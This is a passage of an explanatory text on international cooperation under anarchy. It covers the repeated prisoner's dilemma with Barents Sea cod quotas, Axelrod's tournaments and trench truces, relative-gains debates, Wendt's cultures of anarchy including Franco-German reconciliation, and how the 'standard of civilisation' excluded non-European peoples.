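Waltz replies that every theory leaves most things out, and that his was meant to explain only a few important facts, such as why wars keep recurring. Structural realists add that the struggle for power matters most because a state that loses it may lose everything else. Neither superpower would have given up its missiles for the smallpox campaign, but the campaign never required that choice, and neither does most business between governments.

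## When can self-interested states cooperate without enforcement?

Self-interested states can keep an agreement without an enforcer if they expect to deal with each other again and each can punish the other for a breach. Norway and Russia have jointly set quotas for Barents Sea cod since the 1970s, and continued to do so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No higher authority can make either country keep to its share. But they fish the same stock every year, and if one takes too much, the other can do the same next season.

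### The prisoner's dilemma

Theorists usually study such agreements with the prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. Suppose two countries share a stock of cod, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep to its quota or overfish. The table shows the payoff to the country that is choosing. The numbers come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984), the best-known book on the subject.

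| | The other keeps its quota | The other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the quota** | 3 | 0 |
| **Overfish** | 5 | 1 |

If the other country keeps its quota, overfishing brings 5 instead of 3. If the other country overfishes, doing the same brings 1 instead of 0. Each country therefore does better by overfishing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, a hunter who is sure of his companions will stay at his post, but trust alone doesn't help here, because a country that is certain its neighbour will keep its quota gets the most by overfishing.

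The countries may behave differently if they play repeatedly. But if both know which season will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that season, since there is no later one to protect. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the season before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Cooperation therefore depends on nobody knowing when the dealings will end.

### How much the future has to count

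The discount factor measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now, so a high discount factor means a long shadow of the future. It is below 1 because governments prefer gains sooner and because the relationship may end before the next period. If a government values next year's catch at 95 per cent of this year's, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the agreement will still matter by then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

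If the discount factor is *d*, a payoff of 3 in every period is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*).

Suppose each country will keep its quota until the other overfishes, and will then overfish for good. A country that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the quota is at least as good if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

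Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2.

Permanent punishment is harsh, so a government may prefer tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other side did last time. This milder rule works only if governments are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, a government can overfish one year, keep to its quota the next year while the other side retaliates, and then overfish again. Its payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0, which is worth 5/(1 − *d*²) in total, where *d* is the discount factor. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3(1 + *d*) ≥ 5, so *d* must be at least 2/3. If *d* is 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and alternating is worth about 7.8, so tit-for-tat doesn't deter overfishing, although permanent punishment would.

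### Axelrod's tournaments

To find out which strategy does well against many others, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the game. Fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that never did would score 200 each.

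The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average score of 504. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect (cheat), except perhaps in the last few moves. The best program that wasn't nice averaged 401.

Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time each game had a small chance of ending after every move, so nobody could plan for the last one. All the entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before, but only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again.

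Axelrod attributes tit-for-tat's success to four qualities. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, so it avoids needless quarrels. It retaliates at once, so the other player doesn't gain by cheating, but it forgives after a single retaliation. It is also simple enough for the other player to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single game, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by helping many of its opponents score well too.

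The result depended on who else entered. A more forgiving program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, where other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate. Axelrod proves that no strategy is best against all opponents when future payoffs matter enough.

He also shows that universal cheating is stable, because a single cooperator among cheats loses by its first friendly move and gains nothing later. A small group of cooperators can do better. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player scores 30 with another tit-for-tat player and 9 with a cheat, while cheats score 10 with each other. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than cheating once about 5 per cent of its dealings are with other tit-for-tat players. A few governments that mostly trade with one another could start to cooperate even if the rest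 of the world did not.

### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's best historical case is the Western Front in the First World War. Between the big battles, many British, French and German soldiers avoided killing one another as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod relies on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected letters, diaries and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions there.

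The truces often began by accident. In late 1914 both sides fetched their rations after dark, and the shooting stopped for a while. One soldier later explained that nobody shelled the wagons behind the German trenches because the Germans would then shell the British wagons, and both sides would go hungry. Commanders punished open truces, so the soldiers learned to cooperate without talking. They fired at the same place at the same time each evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but gave the enemy time to take cover.

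Soldiers who showed restraint also made sure the enemy knew they could retaliate. German snipers showed their skill by shooting at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. If someone broke the truce, the other side often fired back two or three shots for every one.

The same units faced each other for long enough to make this worthwhile. When a battalion left the front after about eight days, its men told their replacements how the local arrangement worked. The system broke down once headquarters ordered frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could miss on purpose when they fired their rifles, but they could not fake a raid, because the generals expected either prisoners or casualties.

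The statistician Andrew Gelman has questioned whether the trench truces were a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who put his head up to shoot was in more danger than one who stayed down, so he may have had little to gain by breaking the truce even for a day. Axelrod had already argued that killing enemies now would improve a unit's chances if a major battle came later. That is a plausible motive for a battalion, but less so for a tired private. If Gelman is right, the truces show that enemies can coordinate without talking, but they are weaker evidence that reciprocity can overcome a real temptation to cheat.

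### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two countries both use it, and one overfishes by accident because a ministry miscounts its catch. The other retaliates the next year, the first retaliates the year after, and they continue to alternate. Another mistake may end the cycle or leave both overfishing every year. If mistakes are equally likely on each side, the two countries will spend equal time in each of the table's four outcomes in the long run. Each will average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 per period, instead of the 3 it would get without mistakes. The average is the same even if mistakes are very rare, because it then takes longer for another mistake to restore cooperation.

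Something similar happened in Axelrod's first tournament. One program played tit-for-tat but defected without provocation about one time in ten. Against tit-for-tat, two such defections led both programs to defect from move 26 until the end, and they scored 241 and 236.

People can sometimes prevent this by explaining themselves. After a German salvo interrupted a quiet afternoon, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet and called out an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Governments can do the same through their embassies, if the other side believes them. A government can also let a single breach pass, though the program that finished 24th shows the risk.

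### What people do in laboratories

Economists have tested these ideas by paying volunteers to play the game. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, a fixed chance of another round replaced the discount factor.

The prospect of another round makes people cooperate, but they have to learn this by playing. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate, for one set of payoffs, how the share of people who begin by cooperating changes when the chance of another round rises from about 10 to about 90 per cent. In people's first game, the share rises only from 49 to 62 per cent, but by their fifteenth game it rises from 20 to 81 per cent.

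However, passing the theoretical threshold does not guarantee cooperation. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of players began by cooperating when cooperation could last in theory, compared with 14 per cent when it could not. In some games above the threshold, players hardly cooperated at all. The threshold of 1/2 is calculated by assuming that the other player will cooperate until someone cheats. A player who isn't sure of that also has to consider how much she loses if she cooperates and the other player doesn't.

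Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate until someone cheats or to cheat from the start. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is then worth trying only if the discount factor is at least 0.6. In the experiments, meeting even this stricter condition did not guarantee cooperation, and players commonly cooperated only when trying it was not very risky.

Players also adapt to mistakes. In experiments where they could not be sure what their partner had done, many waited for two or three signs of defection before retaliating, or resumed cooperating more readily afterwards.

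Students playing for small sums are a poor model of a foreign ministry, and a government cannot practise against fifteen opponents before dealing with an actual rival. The experiments are more useful for testing the theory. They support its claim that expected future dealings encourage cooperation, but count against the common assumption that people will cooperate whenever they could sustain cooperation.

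### Payoffs, repetition and numbers

*Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), a collection edited by the American political scientist Kenneth Oye, applied this reasoning to arms races, trade wars, debt and the crisis of 1914. Oye explained the differences between these cases mainly by the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players.

States need more patience to cooperate when the temptation to cheat is larger. If overfishing alone brought 9 instead of 5, permanent punishment would sustain the quota only at a discount factor of 3/4 or more. If it brought 4, a discount factor of 1/3 would be enough. Governments can sometimes change these payoffs. For instance, a government that buys weapons suited mainly to defence gains less from a surprise attack and gives its neighbour less to fear.

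States can lengthen the shadow of the future by dividing a large bargain into small steps. Under the 1979 peace treaty, Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in stages until 1982, and the two countries exchanged ambassadors after the first major withdrawal. If Egypt had refused to send an ambassador, Israel would still have held a large part of Sinai, which it could have withheld in response. It would have had no land left to withhold if it had returned the whole peninsula at once.

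Cooperation gets harder as the number of states grows. If ten countries share a stock of cod and one overfishes, any country that overfishes in return also hurts the eight that kept to their quotas. The nine could instead impose trade sanctions on the offender, but sanctions cost the countries that impose them, and each would like the others to pay. It may also be hard to tell which country overfished.

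Laboratory evidence supports this. In one of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, members of groups of six or fourteen met a random, anonymous partner in each round, and cooperation soon fell to about the level expected of strangers who meet only once. Groups of four in another experiment cooperated more, and eventually cooperated most when they could see which member had done what. *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky's (2022) survey of the theory, also stresses who deals with whom, what they can observe and how they can reward or punish one another. States have an advantage here because there are fewer than two hundred of them and they are rarely anonymous.

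### What treaties and organisations add

States can't retaliate against a breach they don't notice. Around 2005, by Norwegian estimates, trawlers were taking about 100,000 tonnes of Barents Sea cod a year beyond the quotas. Many transferred their catch at sea to cargo ships, which landed it in other European ports. From May 2007 the countries of the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission refused frozen fish from foreign ships unless each ship's home government confirmed that the ship had a quota. This made cheating easier to detect and less profitable. Although the commission had no patrol ships of its own, the illegal catch had almost disappeared within a few years.

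Robert Keohane, another American political scientist, gave the general explanation in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that governments would keep many of the rules and organisations of the postwar period even as American dominance declined, because these were useful and would be hard to replace. Many scholars had attributed the economic cooperation after 1945 to that dominance and expected the two to decline together.

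He distinguished cooperation from harmony. If two governments would each do what the other wants anyway, they don't need an agreement. Cooperation requires at least one of them to change its policy. Organisations make this easier by collecting information, providing a regular place to bargain and defining in advance what counts as a breach. They also connect each agreement to many others, so a government that cheats on one may find it harder to get the next. In the game, this reduces mistakes and gives each player more to lose by cheating.

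Keohane's own evidence is mixed. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency. When the revolution in Iran cut supplies in 1979, governments and companies rushed to buy, the agency did little to stop them, and the price more than doubled. When Iraq and Iran went to war the next year, the agency urged members to use their stocks instead of rushing to buy, and there was less panic. The agency may have learned from its earlier failure, but members also had much fuller stocks in 1980.

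This kind of evidence has a deeper problem, which Downs and his colleagues identified in treaties. Governments create organisations mostly where they already want to cooperate, so success there may owe little to the organisation. The port rules for cod are better evidence than most, because the quotas and the fish were already there when the rules came in, and the cheating stopped afterwards.

### What if the other side gains more?

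The American political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that Keohane and Axelrod had misunderstood what states fear. In their theory, a government worries that its partner will cheat. Grieco argued that it also worries about a partner who keeps the agreement and gains more from it, since today's trading partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

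where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap. Suppose a deal brings 4 to one country and 6 to the other. If *k* is 1, the first country values the deal at 4 − 2, or 2, and accepts. If *k* is 3, it values the deal at 4 − 6, or −2, and refuses, even though it would be richer and nobody would cheat. Grieco expected *k* to be high between enemies and low between allies, though never zero.

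His main evidence came from trade rules that the United States and the European Community agreed on in 1979. He found that some worked well, but those on government purchasing and technical standards did not. He blamed these failures partly on European fears that American firms would gain more. But the two sides were close allies who did not expect to fight each other, and European governments may simply have been protecting their own companies, which lobbied them.

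Duncan Snidal answered in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters most when there are only two states. Suppose the two countries that gain 4 and 6 from a deal are among ten in the world. By signing, the first falls 2 behind its partner but moves 4 ahead of each of the eight countries outside the deal. If it refuses, its partner may sign with one of them instead. Snidal's argument applies less well to a country with one dangerous neighbour, because getting ahead of Portugal would not help South Korea against North Korea.

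Robert Powell asked the same year why a state should care whether its partner gains more. He answered that a partner's larger gain is dangerous only if the partner can use it to win a war worth fighting. When war would bring only small losses, a slight advantage may tempt the stronger side to attack, so both states have to watch who gains more. When the losses would be very large, the same advantage doesn't make an attack worthwhile, and each state can judge a deal by its own gain. The states in Powell's model care only about their own gains in both cases, and the losses they would suffer in a war determine whether they can cooperate.

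Powell's reply is the more useful one because it helps identify where Grieco's argument holds. It suggests that Grieco is right about rivals that might profit from war and wrong about countries for which war would be ruinous. It also helps explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could sign arms treaties while each was trying to gain an advantage over the other.

### When a breach can eliminate the other side

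All these calculations assume that the victim of a breach will be there next time. Axelrod explicitly assumes that his players cannot eliminate each other or leave the game. He also describes what happens when one side becomes too weak to matter. Customers stop paying a manufacturer that is about to go bankrupt, and Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought he would lose to Caesar. In trench warfare, the artillery had less interest in the truces than the infantry because artillery was harder for the enemy to hit.

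Since Axelrod excludes elimination, the following case is only an illustration that adds it to his game. Suppose a country can try to destroy its neighbour. If it succeeds, it gets 5 in every period from then on, because nobody is left to retaliate. If it fails, it gets 0 from then on. If it stays at peace, it gets 3 in every period. Let *q* be its chance of success. Attack pays if

5*q*/(1 − *d*) > 3/(1 − *d*)

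The discount factor cancels out, which leaves *q* > 0.6. A country with a 70 per cent chance of success therefore does better on average by attacking, however patient it is. In the ordinary game, a patient player keeps the agreement because the punishment lasts longer than the gain, but here the gain lasts as long as the peace would have.

Attacking becomes more attractive if the neighbour might strike too. Suppose that in every period of peace there is a one in ten chance that the neighbour will destroy the country, leaving it with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is now worth about 16 instead of 30, while victory is still worth 50, so attack pays if its chance of success is above 32 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold falls below 6 per cent. Patience now encourages war, because a patient country cares more about the many future periods in which its neighbour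 might attack. Hobbes's individuals reason in much the same way when they strike first.

The result reverses if the neighbour can retaliate. If its submarines would survive and destroy the attacker's cities, victory might be worth only 2 per period, so peace at 3 would be better even if the attack were certain to succeed. Reciprocity therefore works only when the victim can still retaliate. A country whose neighbour cheats on a cod quota still has all its trawlers to respond with, but one whose neighbour cheats on a disarmament treaty may have no way to respond.

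## Can the same anarchy produce enemies, rivals or friends?

The United States has less to fear from five hundred British nuclear weapons than from five North Korean ones, as Wendt pointed out in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Anarchy can't explain the difference, because no government stands above Britain or North Korea to stop it from attacking. Wendt thinks the difference depends on how states have learned to see one another. He had argued in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992) that self-help, which Waltz derived from anarchy, is a practice states learn from dealing with one another, and that they could have learned a different one.

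### A first encounter

To show this, Wendt imagines two parties who have never met. Both want to survive and both can fight, but neither has a drive to conquer or any past quarrel with the other. They get to know each other in steps:

1. One party makes a gesture. It may advance, retreat, wave its weapons or lay them down.
2. The other party guesses what the gesture means. It considers what it can observe, such as numbers, noise and direction, and what it would itself intend by such a gesture.
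3. It answers with a gesture based on that guess.
4. The first party interprets the answer and acts again.

After enough rounds of interaction, each party has a settled view of the other and of how to behave towards it. If one keeps threatening the other, the threatened party will learn to look after only itself, and its behaviour will then seem to confirm the first party's suspicions.

Wendt asks how people would respond to the arrival of aliens, with whom they share no government. If a thousand spaceships destroyed New York, people would treat the aliens as enemies. If a single ship came with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would be wary but probably try to reassure the visitors.

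Real first encounters could go wrong at the second step. In December 1642 two Dutch ships under Abel Tasman anchored off the South Island of New Zealand. Māori came out in canoes, called to the ships and blew an instrument that sounded like a trumpet. Tasman had his sailors play trumpets in reply. The Māori were probably issuing a challenge, so the Dutch may have accepted a fight without knowing it. The next day a canoe rammed a Dutch boat, and four sailors died. As Wendt would expect, the outcome depended on what each side thought the other meant. A realist could add that the Dutch would have been safer if they had assumed the worst.

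Wendt also concedes that a single aggressive state can force all the others to rely on self-help. He thinks that if such a state appears early, the others must each arm or perish, but if they have already learned to defend one another, they may defeat it together. In his book, he goes further and accepts that aggressive states would probably have done best in the earliest systems. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE, compared with about 200 today. So anarchy may make self-help the likely starting point, even if it does not make self-help necessary.

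E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* objects that Wendt claims to start before any society exists but takes his two actors for granted. Wendt does give them an organisation and a wish to survive. A realist might say that these, together with weapons and some doubt about the other side, are all Waltz's argument needs. Wendt answers that people act on what is likely, not on everything that is possible, and that they can judge what is likely only by watching what the other side does.

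### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt's book describes three cultures of anarchy, each based on a different view that states share of one another:

- Enemies deny each other's right to exist. Only weakness or fear limits the violence they use.
- Rivals accept each other's right to exist but may still fight over territory and other disputes.
- Friends settle their disputes without war or the threat of war, and they defend one another against outsiders.

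Wendt calls these cultures Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian. He adapted the names from Martin Wight and uses them as labels, not as readings of the three philosophers. Hobbes thought the subjects of hostile sovereigns could still farm and trade, so the states he describes are better off than Wendt's "Hobbesian" ones. Kant expected lasting peace among republics, but Wendt leaves open whether other kinds of states, such as Islamic or socialist ones, could also become friends.

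Friends expect their relationship to last, while allies plan for the day when they may fight each other again. Wendt suggests that NATO began as an alliance against the Soviet Union and gradually became more like a friendship. Friends can still have serious disputes, as the United States and Canada have had over fishing, but they don't use their armies to win them.

When states are enemies, the strong conquer the weak and few can stay neutral. Rivals may fight just as often, but their wars usually stop short of destroying a state. Wendt argues that Waltz was describing rivals, because Waltz's states want security more than conquest and rarely cease to exist. If so, Waltz mistook the effects of one culture for the effects of anarchy itself. Waltz could answer that states are cautious because conquest provokes resistance, not because they respect one another's rights.

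Enemies share a culture too. They know how to threaten, make war and surrender, and each expects the other to know it. Bull associated shared rules with cooperation, but Wendt thinks shared ideas can just as easily sustain a conflict.

### Coercion, self-interest and belief

States may follow the rules of a culture because others force them to, because doing so serves their interests, or because they believe the rules are right. Any of these motives can support any of the three cultures, which makes nine combinations. Some examples in the table are historical, while others only show what a combination would look like.

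| Motive | Enemies | Rivals | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coercion** | Hitler forced his neighbours into a total war they did not want. | A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. | States cooperate only because a nuclear war would kill them all. |
| **Self-interest** | A state seizes a weak neighbour before a competitor can. | A state respects a border because it wants to trade. | A state defends its partners for as long as this makes it safer. |
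| **Belief** | An army needs a mortal enemy to justify its own importance. | The United States leaves the Bahamas alone. | France and Germany may be friends of this kind today. |

No state could stop the United States from conquering the Bahamas, Wendt's example, so coercion does not explain why it holds back. The United States would probably lose more than it gained from conquest, but Wendt doubts that anyone in Washington has ever made that calculation. He thinks American leaders accept the rule of sovereignty so fully that they would not even consider an invasion.

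All three motives can produce the same behaviour, so to tell them apart one would have to see what a state does when breaking the rule becomes easy and profitable. The United States has had little to gain from conquering the Bahamas, which makes this case a weak test.

The motive also affects how long a culture lasts. States that are enemies only because others force them to be may change quickly once the pressure stops, but change will be much harder if they have come to value the struggle itself. Wendt points out that, contrary to a common assumption, the more people think ideas matter, the more stable they should expect cultures to be.

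### Four causes of change

Wendt names four developments that could turn rivals into friends:

- Interdependence means that the result for each state depends on what the others choose.
- Common fate means that something threatens the states as a group, such as an aggressor or a shared environmental danger.
- Growing alike means that states come to have similar institutions, which removes some causes of conflict and makes it easier for them to see one another as members of one group.
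- Self-restraint means that states hold back from exploiting one another.

He thinks self-restraint must be present, along with at least one of the first three. Interdependence alone may make a state afraid of being exploited, and a common threat may lead each state to save itself. Being very alike did not stop Europe's monarchies from fighting one another for centuries. Self-restraint matters because a government will not tie its safety to another's if it expects the other to take advantage.

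States may start to cooperate for selfish reasons. But Wendt thinks that if two governments keep acting as friends, each will eventually come to see itself as the other's friend. In his account, cooperation can change what states want, whereas Axelrod's players can learn to cooperate while remaining selfish.

### France and Germany after 1945

France and Germany fought three major wars in seventy years. After the third, French leaders at first wanted to keep Germany weak. They hoped to separate the Rhineland from Germany, and in 1947 they turned the Saar, a German coal region, into a French protectorate.

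The Soviet threat soon gave France and West Germany a common fate. They were also becoming more alike, since both were now democracies with market economies, although the occupying powers had a large part in making West Germany so. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling the two countries' coal and steel, which would make a war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The resulting Coal and Steel Community made each country depend on the other for the materials of war.

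Both governments also showed restraint. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The next year France let the people of the Saar vote on a plan to place the region under European supervision. About two-thirds rejected it, and France allowed the Saar to join West Germany in 1957. In 1963 the two governments signed a treaty that committed them to regular meetings and led to exchanges for millions of young people.

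The motives seem to have changed. Germany kept the peace in 1945 because foreign armies occupied it. In the 1950s both countries had much to gain from cooperation. By 2019, when they signed a treaty promising each other military help if attacked, they were following both of Wendt's rules of friendship. It is hard to say when, or how far, belief replaced interest as the motive.

A realist can explain most of this without friendship. American troops protected both countries, the Soviet army gave them a reason to stay together, and from 1960 France had nuclear weapons that would have made a German invasion suicidal. The end of the Cold War offers a better test. Germany reunified in 1990, with a much larger population than France, and the Soviet Union collapsed the next year. Some realists expected the old rivalries to return, and President Mitterrand was uneasy about reunification. But over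 the next two decades France and Germany cut their armies and adopted a common currency.

In 2025 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he wanted the strongest conventional army in Europe. France did not start arming against Germany, although French and German companies were quarrelling over who should lead a joint fighter-jet project. This fits Wendt's account well, but it does not rule out the realist one, because France still had its nuclear weapons, American troops were still in Germany, and Russia had again become a common threat.

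### Why do so few states die?

Wendt's main evidence that most states are now rivals rather than enemies is that so few disappear. Monaco and Singapore survive even though stronger states could conquer them. Realists reply that states are hard to destroy, but Wendt says this does not explain why the weakest states survive among strong ones.

He dates the low death rate of states from 1648, the year of the Peace of Westphalia, which is much too early. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, Japan annexed Korea in 1910, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Since 1945 conquest has permanently eliminated almost no recognised state, with South Vietnam as the main exception. If mutual recognition had been enough to protect states, the change should have come earlier. But the United Nations Charter, American dominance and nuclear weapons all arrived in 1945, so we cannot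 tell from the date which of them caused the change.

Lesotho is a more useful case because South Africa surrounds it and no great power had promised to defend it. In 1982 South African commandos raided its capital and killed 42 people, and in 1986 a South African blockade helped bring down its government. Yet South Africa did not annex it, which is how Wendt expects rivals to behave. But the apartheid government also did not want more than a million additional black subjects, and it had already got much of what it wanted through the blockade.

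The end of the Cold War is better evidence that ideas matter. Wendt observes that the great powers changed their behaviour dramatically after 1989, but the distribution of power did not change until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A realist can reply that the Soviet economy had been in trouble for years, which may explain why Soviet leaders wanted better relations and lower spending on weapons. But economic decline does not by itself explain why Western governments stopped fearing a country that still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

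### Can a state know what others intend?

The American political scientist Dale Copeland objects in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* that Wendt neglects uncertainty. In the version of the essay in *Constructivism and International Relations*, he argues that states have to watch relative power because they can't be sure of "the present and especially the future intentions of others".

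A state's present intentions are hard to judge because an aggressor can make friendly gestures too. Suppose a government thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful neighbour would certainly make a friendly speech, but so would 80 per cent of aggressors. After hearing the speech, the government should put the chance that its neighbour is peaceful at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent. If the neighbour instead withdraws its tanks from the border, which a peaceful state would certainly do but only 10 per cent of aggressors would, the chance rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. States can therefore learn about each other as Wendt describes, but mostly from gestures that few aggressors would make.

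In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made such a gesture when he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. But no gesture can reveal what a later government will want. Gorbachev lost power three years later, and in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine.

Wendt replies that no knowledge is completely certain. People living under a government can't be sure that it will keep the peace either, as civil wars show. He thinks it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden to treat each other as enemies merely because one of them might change. Uncertainty also can't explain why the United States fears North Korea more than Britain, since the future of both is uncertain.

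This reply works well for countries with a long record of peace, but less well when a mistake would be fatal, because a government may then have good reason to guard against even a small risk. Copeland's objection therefore gives even friendly states a reason to keep some means of defence, though it does not show that all states must fear one another.

### Can friends become rivals again?

Wendt does not think progress is inevitable, but he expects states not to move backwards without a large shock, such as an invasion or a domestic revolution. He compares states with voters, who fight to keep the vote once they have it, so governments almost never take it away.

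The comparison overlooks a large exception. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, and white governments later took it from most of them. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. Wendt's own distinction between motives helps explain the reversal. Many white Southerners had accepted black voting only under federal pressure, and their acceptance ended not long after the pressure did.

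A similar explanation might fit Russia and Ukraine. Russia recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty, but it annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2021 Vladimir Putin wrote that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and the next year he sent an army towards Kyiv. That looks like a move from rivalry to enmity. Wendt's defenders can say that Russia had never really believed in Ukraine's sovereignty, but if they say this only after a reversal, no reversal could count against the theory.

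The American threats against Greenland are harder to explain in this way, because the United States and Denmark had been allies since 1949. In Wendt's account, friends do not threaten each other with war, so the United States had already broken that rule when Trump ruled out force in January 2026. A month earlier, Denmark's military intelligence service had warned that the United States no longer excluded using force even against allies. The change followed an American election, without an invasion or revolution in either country.

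Other states moved closer together in the same years. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after decades outside any military alliance, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine convinced them they could not rely on neutrality.

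## Whom did the society of states leave outside its rules?

In Wendt's account, rival states accept each other's right to exist, but the governments that accepted Denmark's right did not extend it to the Cherokee or the kingdoms of the Congo. The rules of international society protected communities that its members recognised as sovereign states. Weaker peoples without that recognition often could not rely on the rules, even if they had signed treaties. Anyone explaining how states keep order without a government therefore has to ask who counted as a state.

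The laws of war are an example. In 1899 most governments at a peace conference in The Hague promised not to use bullets that expand inside the body, but the promise bound them only in wars with one another. Britain refused to sign until 1907, and its delegate argued that soldiers needed such bullets to stop a charging "savage". African kingdoms could not appeal to the declaration, because nobody had invited them to the conference.

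### Contact without shared rules

Bull cited the Spanish conquerors and the peoples of the Americas as an example of contact without shared rules. *Class on Hedley Bull* points out that the Spaniards, like the Mongols, had a moral justification that their victims did not share. From about 1513, Spanish commanders were supposed to read the *Requerimiento* aloud before they attacked, though few of the listeners understood Spanish. The document stated that a pope had given these lands to the Spanish crown and that people who refused to submit would be to blame for their own deaths.

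In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting at Cajamarca, seized him and killed thousands of his followers. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold for his freedom. The Spaniards took the gold but executed him the next year. This was not order by Bull's standard, because Atahualpa's people lost their safety and possessions and could not trust a Spanish promise.

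Shared rules might not have saved Atahualpa, who had just fought a civil war against his half-brother even though they shared a religion and a royal family. *Class on Hedley Bull* suggests, however, that Bull would have expected shared rules to help, because nobody accepts ideas that call for their own subjugation, so an invader who shared his victims' ideas would have less excuse to attack them.

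Europeans and the indigenous peoples of the Americas could also make rules together. The historian Charles Gibson noted that the English, French, Dutch and Portuguese all made treaties with these peoples, and asked why there seemed to be no evidence of Spanish ones. Spain made at least one, with the Mapuche of southern Chile. The Mapuche destroyed seven Spanish towns after 1598, and in 1641 the Spanish governor accepted the Biobío River as the frontier between the two sides. The Mapuche stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the early 1880s.

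Signing a treaty did not make a people members of international society, though. The Cherokee had several treaties with the United States, and by 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper. When Georgia tried to impose its laws on them, they sued. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, ruling that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The next year, in a case brought by a missionary, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 American soldiers began to drive some 16,000 Cherokee from their homes, under a treaty that most Cherokee leaders had rejected, and about 4,000 died.

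### The standard of civilisation

Europeans had not always treated distant peoples as outsiders. In 1689 Russia and China settled their border at Nerchinsk as equals. Richard Little explains in *Reassessing the Expansion of the International Society* (E-International Relations) that Europeans then controlled the seas but could seldom push far inland, so they dealt with Asian rulers as equals or even accepted a subordinate position.

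The change came in the nineteenth century, according to Little. Steamships could now travel up African and Chinese rivers, guns fired faster and further, and better medicine kept European soldiers alive in the tropics. He argues that these inventions could have just led to more trade between equals, and that the crucial change was in how Europeans and Americans saw themselves. Their lawyers began to write of "modern civilized states" and refused statehood to many rulers whom earlier Europeans had treated as sovereign.

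Gerrit Gong gave the fullest account of this test in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). A country that wanted full membership had to meet five requirements:

- It protected life, property, trade and religion, especially those of foreigners.
- It had a working administration and could defend itself.
- It followed international law and had published laws and courts that treated foreigners fairly.
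- It kept up permanent diplomatic relations.
- It broadly followed the customs of "civilised" countries, which ruled out practices such as polygamy and slavery.

In 1883 the jurist James Lorimer, who argued for an international government by analogy with domestic society, ranked humanity in three groups. He granted full recognition to "civilised" nations, partial recognition to "barbarous" ones such as Turkey, China and Japan, and recognition only as human beings to "savages".

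The standard was partly workable as a test. A foreign lawyer could check whether a country had published a criminal code, but nobody could say exactly how much civilisation was enough. Bull noted that European states did not meet every part of the standard, and the United States was a full member of the society of states while it still had four million slaves. The governments that judged whether a country met the standard also benefited when it failed, because they kept their privileges there. The Ottoman Empire was formally admitted to the European legal system in 1856, yet most foreigners there kept their own courts until the First World War.

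### China and Japan

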